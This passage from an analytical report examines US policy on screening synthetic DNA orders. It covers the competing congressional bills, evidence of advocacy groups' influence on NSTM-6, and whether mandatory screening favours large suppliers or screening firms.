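The two bills in Congress offer a similar opportunity. S. 3741, the Senate bill, covers benchtop machines as well as synthetic DNA. It would have the Commerce Department list the dangerous sequences, and it calls for audits and adversarial tests. NTI says that S. 3741 and the House bill, H.R. 10197, each have their own strengths, and it asks the sponsors to merge them. A clause that appears in only one of the bills is more informative than one they share, because the other bill's drafters did without it.

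NTI's description of the merged bill suggests which clauses to compare:

- whether resellers must screen
- whether the duty extends to sales to foreign customers
- whether Commerce must issue rules within a year
- whether it must review them every two years
- whether NIST must test screeners with AI-designed sequences

For each difference, a researcher would look for requests that reached the sponsors before they introduced the bill. NTI's list dates from 12 November 2026, too late to have influenced either bill as introduced, but it could work well as evidence for a later bill. NTI wants Congress to pass a merged version early in its next session, after the current bills lapse. If the new bill adopts items that both old bills lacked and that only NTI had requested, the case for NTI's influence will be much stronger than any available for NSTM-6.

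Open opposition makes it easier to identify who may have influenced a policy, as an earlier state bill shows. In February 2021 a Maryland legislator introduced a bill to certify DNA suppliers and fine uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. Gronvall testified for it. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry association, testified against it, arguing that the issue needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. The bill's supporters withdrew it on 5 April. The association had opposed the bill on the record and got the outcome it wanted, so its opposition is a plausible cause of the withdrawal, though a lack of votes or time could also explain it.

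### What advocates claim for themselves

Monrad and colleagues published their account the day after NSTM-6 came out. They call the policy a major milestone "for our effort" and thank "the champions inside and outside of government who made it happen", but they do not claim to have written any provision. They describe Alexanian as a key adviser to many major policy efforts. This is evidence that she had access, but she was joining their staff, so they had reason to praise her. Their roadmap came out only five months before the policy, when the drafting may already have been well advanced.

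The post concedes that the policy leaves problems unsolved, that screening only gene-length DNA is no longer sufficient by itself, and that its authors might one day give screening a lower priority. It is more credible on these points because people claiming a complete victory would probably have left them out.

Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins centre, attribute the political momentum to a combination of worrying incidents, ready-to-use policies, and support from both parties and from industry. They count 18 federal actions since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The count includes bills, letters and even a NIST programme page, but it leaves out the HHS draft of 2022 and the final guidance of 2023, which brought the 50-nucleotide figure into official policy. An account of why screening rose up the agenda can therefore be correct without identifying where a provision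 came from.

Claims about other people's success also need checking. Epstein and colleagues state that stakeholder feedback led OSTP to narrow its definition of a sequence of concern. They cite a 2025 article by Godbold, Beal and others, whose title refers to "the case for limiting" the definition to sequences with demonstrated pathogenic function. The cited account of how the change came about was therefore written by people who wanted it. They may well be right, since the two published versions confirm the change and they are likely to know who gave feedback.

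### Do large suppliers gain?

The record-keeping rule shows how mandatory screening could favour the biggest DNA suppliers, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins take seriously. IGSC members had already promised to keep records for at least eight years, so raising the requirement from three years to eight adds little to their work, while a small supplier outside the consortium may need a new system. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. The policy's preamble also notes that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, a point that a large, careful supplier would want officials to recognise.

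Franz and colleagues find these fears largely unpersuasive. In a summary published by AEI, they argue that the market is competitive and fragmented, that cheap screening tools are available, and that regulators can tailor the rules to different kinds of business. They also cite a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Mehta and Hopkins add that a small supplier could hire an outside screening service instead of building its own system, if NIST publishes clear standards.

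The point about cheap tools is strong for sequence screening, since SecureDNA and IBBIS both give their software away. It is weaker for the rest of the job, because commenters told HHS in 2020 that the expensive part was the expert staff who follow up on flagged orders, and free software does not remove that cost. The British figure compares total benefits with total costs, so it could be accurate even if small suppliers bore most of the burden. A fragmented market does not resolve the concern either, because small suppliers are most at risk when costs rise.

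Large suppliers have not always wanted strict rules. In 2009 two of the biggest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fast automated check against a fixed list, with no human review. Critics called it less effective than what many firms were already doing, and the two companies dropped it within months. Both then helped found the IGSC, whose protocol requires an expert to review every match. A researcher therefore cannot infer a supplier's position from its size.

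Screening companies may gain as much as DNA suppliers, because every Adherent Supplier will need a verified screener. Mehta and Hopkins want the government to help that industry grow with tax incentives and export finance. NIST has yet to settle details that will heavily affect how the gains are shared, such as what verification costs, whether a supplier can have its in-house screener verified, and how many false alarms a screener may raise. NIST published drafts and invited comments when it wrote its guidelines on the misuse of AI models. If it does the same for screening, researchers will be able to compare what large and small suppliers ask for with what each gets.
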